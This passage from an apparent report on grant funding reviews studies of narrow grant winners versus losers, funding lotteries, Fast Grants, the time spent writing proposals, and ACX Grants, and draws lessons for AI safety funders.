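After eight years, the narrow winners had received on average about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Yet they had not published more papers or earned more citations. The losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country, but fewer of them applied again. If they had applied as often as the winners, with their success rate per application unchanged, about 15% of them would have won the mid-career grant instead of 10%. The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate when they applied, which could reflect the prestige of the first grant or better proposals that it gave them time to write.

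*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to find the opposite. It looked at junior scientists who applied to NIH between 1990 and 2005 for its standard research grant, worth about $1.3 million over five years. Those who narrowly lost and carried on published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. A narrow loss also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points.

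The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes and partly because they counted different people. A refused applicant can miss out on money and a professorship without writing worse papers. Bol and colleagues followed everyone near the funding cutoff, while Wang and colleagues drew their main conclusion from people who stayed in the NIH system, which more refused applicants than funded ones had left.

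Departures could produce the result. Suppose that in each group, half the scientists average 20 citations per paper and half average 10, so the group averages 15. If all the winners stay but half of the less-cited losers leave, the remaining losers average 16.7 citations, 11% more than the winners, even though being refused a grant improved nobody's work.

Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and removed winners until both groups had lost the same share, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. The losers still did better, so Wang and colleagues concluded that failure itself had probably made some people better. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) reply that this correction can fail if losers apply again only when their recent papers have done very well, because there may not be enough equally successful winners to compare them with.

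Traag and colleagues tested both findings on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later won another grant from the same funder. This Matthew effect was in the same direction as in the Netherlands but much smaller. It arose mainly because winners applied again more often, not because reviewers favoured them. Losers who applied again had higher citation rates than winners who did, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone near the line, or when the gap between the two applications was ten years instead of five. According to one published review of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seems to account for the winners' whole advantage.

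British evidence also suggests that winning a grant helps researchers raise money more than it improves their work. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who had reached the last stage of selection at the Medical Research Council, comparing winners with losers of similar age, background and record. Winners later raised more research money but did not publish more or receive more citations overall. Women who won received more citations than women who lost, while men's results showed no clear difference, but this is only weak evidence that the grants affect women and men differently. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that maternity cover and mentoring may have helped the women, since 14 of the 24 they interviewed took maternity leave during their award.

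These studies suggest that AI safety funders should ask strong unsuccessful applicants to try again, but they give no reason to refuse promising people for their own good. Bol and colleagues recommend telling applicants how close they came, which takes almost no effort. This feedback could matter more in AI safety, where a refused career changer often has no university post to fall back on and may return to their old job. Evaluators should also be wary of treating an earlier grant as proof of ability. A rapid grant followed by a career grant and a fellowship may look like three independent endorsements when the later funders were partly relying on the first.

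The finding that grants barely affected publications is harder to apply to individual researchers working on AI risk. Most of the unsuccessful Dutch and British applicants could continue doing research in their jobs. Someone with no salary may be unable to do the work at all without a grant, so funding them could have a much larger effect.

### Drawing lots among good applications

If evaluators can screen out weak applications but can't reliably rank the good ones, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Pier's team suggested this after its NIH study, and several funders have tried it. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among proposals that a panel judges to be sound and capable of changing their field. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery when its panels can't separate applications near the funding cutoff.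 The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany chose some projects by jury and others by lottery in a programme for daring ideas.

The British Academy began its trial in 2022 with Small Research Grants, which pay up to £10,000 for work in the humanities and social sciences. Assessors decide which applications are good enough, and the Academy picks the winners from these at random. It has reported more applications from minority ethnic researchers and from a wider range of universities. These figures compare different years, and publicity about the new system may have brought in some of the applicants. They also don't show whether the quality of the research changed.

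In a survey of people who had applied to the New Zealand council, 63% supported using a lottery to award Explorer Grants, but only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grants. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, which makes sense because they still had to satisfy the panel before they could enter the draw. A lottery spares evaluators from ranking good applications, but the funder must also shorten the form to save applicants time.

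The British Academy grants are about the right size to be a model for BlueDot's rapid grants or the smallest grants in the grantmaking.ai round. An AI safety fund would need a stricter first stage, because a careless biosecurity project could be dangerous, while a weak history project only wastes £10,000. Draws also suit small projects better than careers, because someone deciding whether to resign would find it hard to plan around a random result. However, the selection they face now is already close to random, though they don't know it.

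A draw would also give funders evidence they lack about what their grants change. If 40 applicants are about equally good and there is money for 20, drawing lots creates two groups that differ only by chance, which the funder can follow and compare. Detecting a difference as large as the Dutch one, 26% against 10%, would take about 90 people in each group, which a busy programme could reach in a few rounds. Detecting the difference that Traag and colleagues found, 20% against 18%, would take about 6,000 in each. A single AI safety fund can therefore detect a large effect of its grants but not a small one.

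### Fast decisions and short forms

Fast Grants is the best-known attempt to speed up research funding. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research. Scientists needed less than half an hour to apply and could ask for $10,000 to $500,000. The first applicants got a decision within 48 hours, and later ones within about two weeks. The programme made more than 260 grants totalling a little over $50 million, an average of roughly $190,000.

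In the organisers' survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These figures may overstate the grants' effect, because recipients were grateful and had to imagine what they would have done without the money. No one ran a slower programme alongside it with similar applicants, so the survey can't show whether quick decisions led to worse choices.

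Fast Grants could make quick decisions more easily than most AI safety funds could. Its applicants were mostly established scientists whose universities had already checked their qualifications, ran their laboratories and could receive the money. A fund that pays an independent researcher has to do much of this itself. The pandemic also created an obvious deadline, and researchers could show within months that a new test or treatment worked. AI safety research can be just as urgent, but evaluators have less evidence about which projects need to start this week. A fund could still copy the 48-hour decision for people another institution has already vetted, such as graduates of a demanding mentoring programme.

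A conventional grant application can take weeks, compared with half an hour for Fast Grants' form. For *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Danielle Herbert and colleagues surveyed 285 scientists who had submitted 632 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, and a resubmitted one took 28. They estimated that the 3,727 proposals the council received in 2012 took about 550 working years to prepare, worth A$66 million in salaries. About a fifth were funded, so researchers spent eight or nine working months on proposals for every grant awarded.

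Proposals that took longer were no more likely to succeed, which weakens the assumption that long forms mostly favor applicants who take care. Effort could still help, since scientists with weaker projects may spend longer trying to improve them. The scientists also estimated their hours from memory.

Those grants were large enough to justify some of the effort, but the same process would make no sense for a $40,000 grant to an individual. If a person's time is worth $50 an hour, 38 eight-hour days are worth $15,200. If one applicant in five succeeds, applicants together spend time worth $76,000 for each grant awarded. AI safety programmes have mostly avoided this problem, though a researcher who fills in different forms for six of them can lose much of the time saved. A shared form would save that researcher more time than shortening any one of the six.

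### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants, the closest comparison outside AI safety. The program supports almost any promising project, and many of the winners are individuals or very small teams. The blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, an acceptance rate of 6.4%. The 39 grants made public range from $5,000 to $150,000 and total about $1.6 million. Their average of roughly $42,000 is almost the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's.

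Such a low acceptance rate makes luck more important. In one set of American grants that Bartoš and Martinková examined, with two reviewers, very low reliability and 5% of applications accepted, about three-quarters of the winners were not in the true top 5%. Alexander told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that some lost because there were conflicts of interest, because money was short, or because nobody could assess the project deeply enough to feel comfortable funding it.

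Experts in each subject volunteered to assess the shortlisted projects. About 100 more offered to help, but no application clearly matched their expertise. AI safety funds short of evaluators could try the same approach, particularly for applications outside their usual subjects. But volunteers can have conflicts of interest. Two of the public grants, each for $50,000, went to projects run by people who evaluate for ACX Grants, and Alexander brought in an outside funder to help cover both. This protects the main donors' money, but a stranger with the same project might not have won a grant.

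A record of finished work helped at least one winner. Markus Englund asked for money to scan 20,000 scientific papers for fabricated data, a popular kind of proposal that Alexander doesn't always expect to succeed. But Englund had already built the software, scanned 92 papers and found irregularities in five, which led to two published corrections. He received $50,000. His case fits Sempere's finding about earlier work at the Long-Term Future Fund.

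Alexander also reports the results of earlier grants. A study of germ-killing ultraviolet lamps produced reassuring safety results, and in 2025 he funded a company that makes the lamps. A campaign for tax credits for kidney donors won the support of 29 members of Congress. A grant in his first round, in 2021, helped someone begin policy work in Australia that grew into what he calls one of the country's most influential AI safety organisations. Alexander mentions these projects because they led to another grant, so they don't show how often the rest failed. His separate updates on past rounds cover more grantees but rely heavily on what grantees tell him.

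The 2025 list also shows why AI projects are hard to compare with others. Project Donor, which received $100,000, helps people who want to donate an organ but have a minor health problem that rules them out. It reports more than 100 completed donations, which somebody could check. Another grant pays $30,000 for a team to explain advanced AI to European Union policymakers. In two years Alexander could count the team's meetings and reports, but even high counts would not show whether Europe had become safer.
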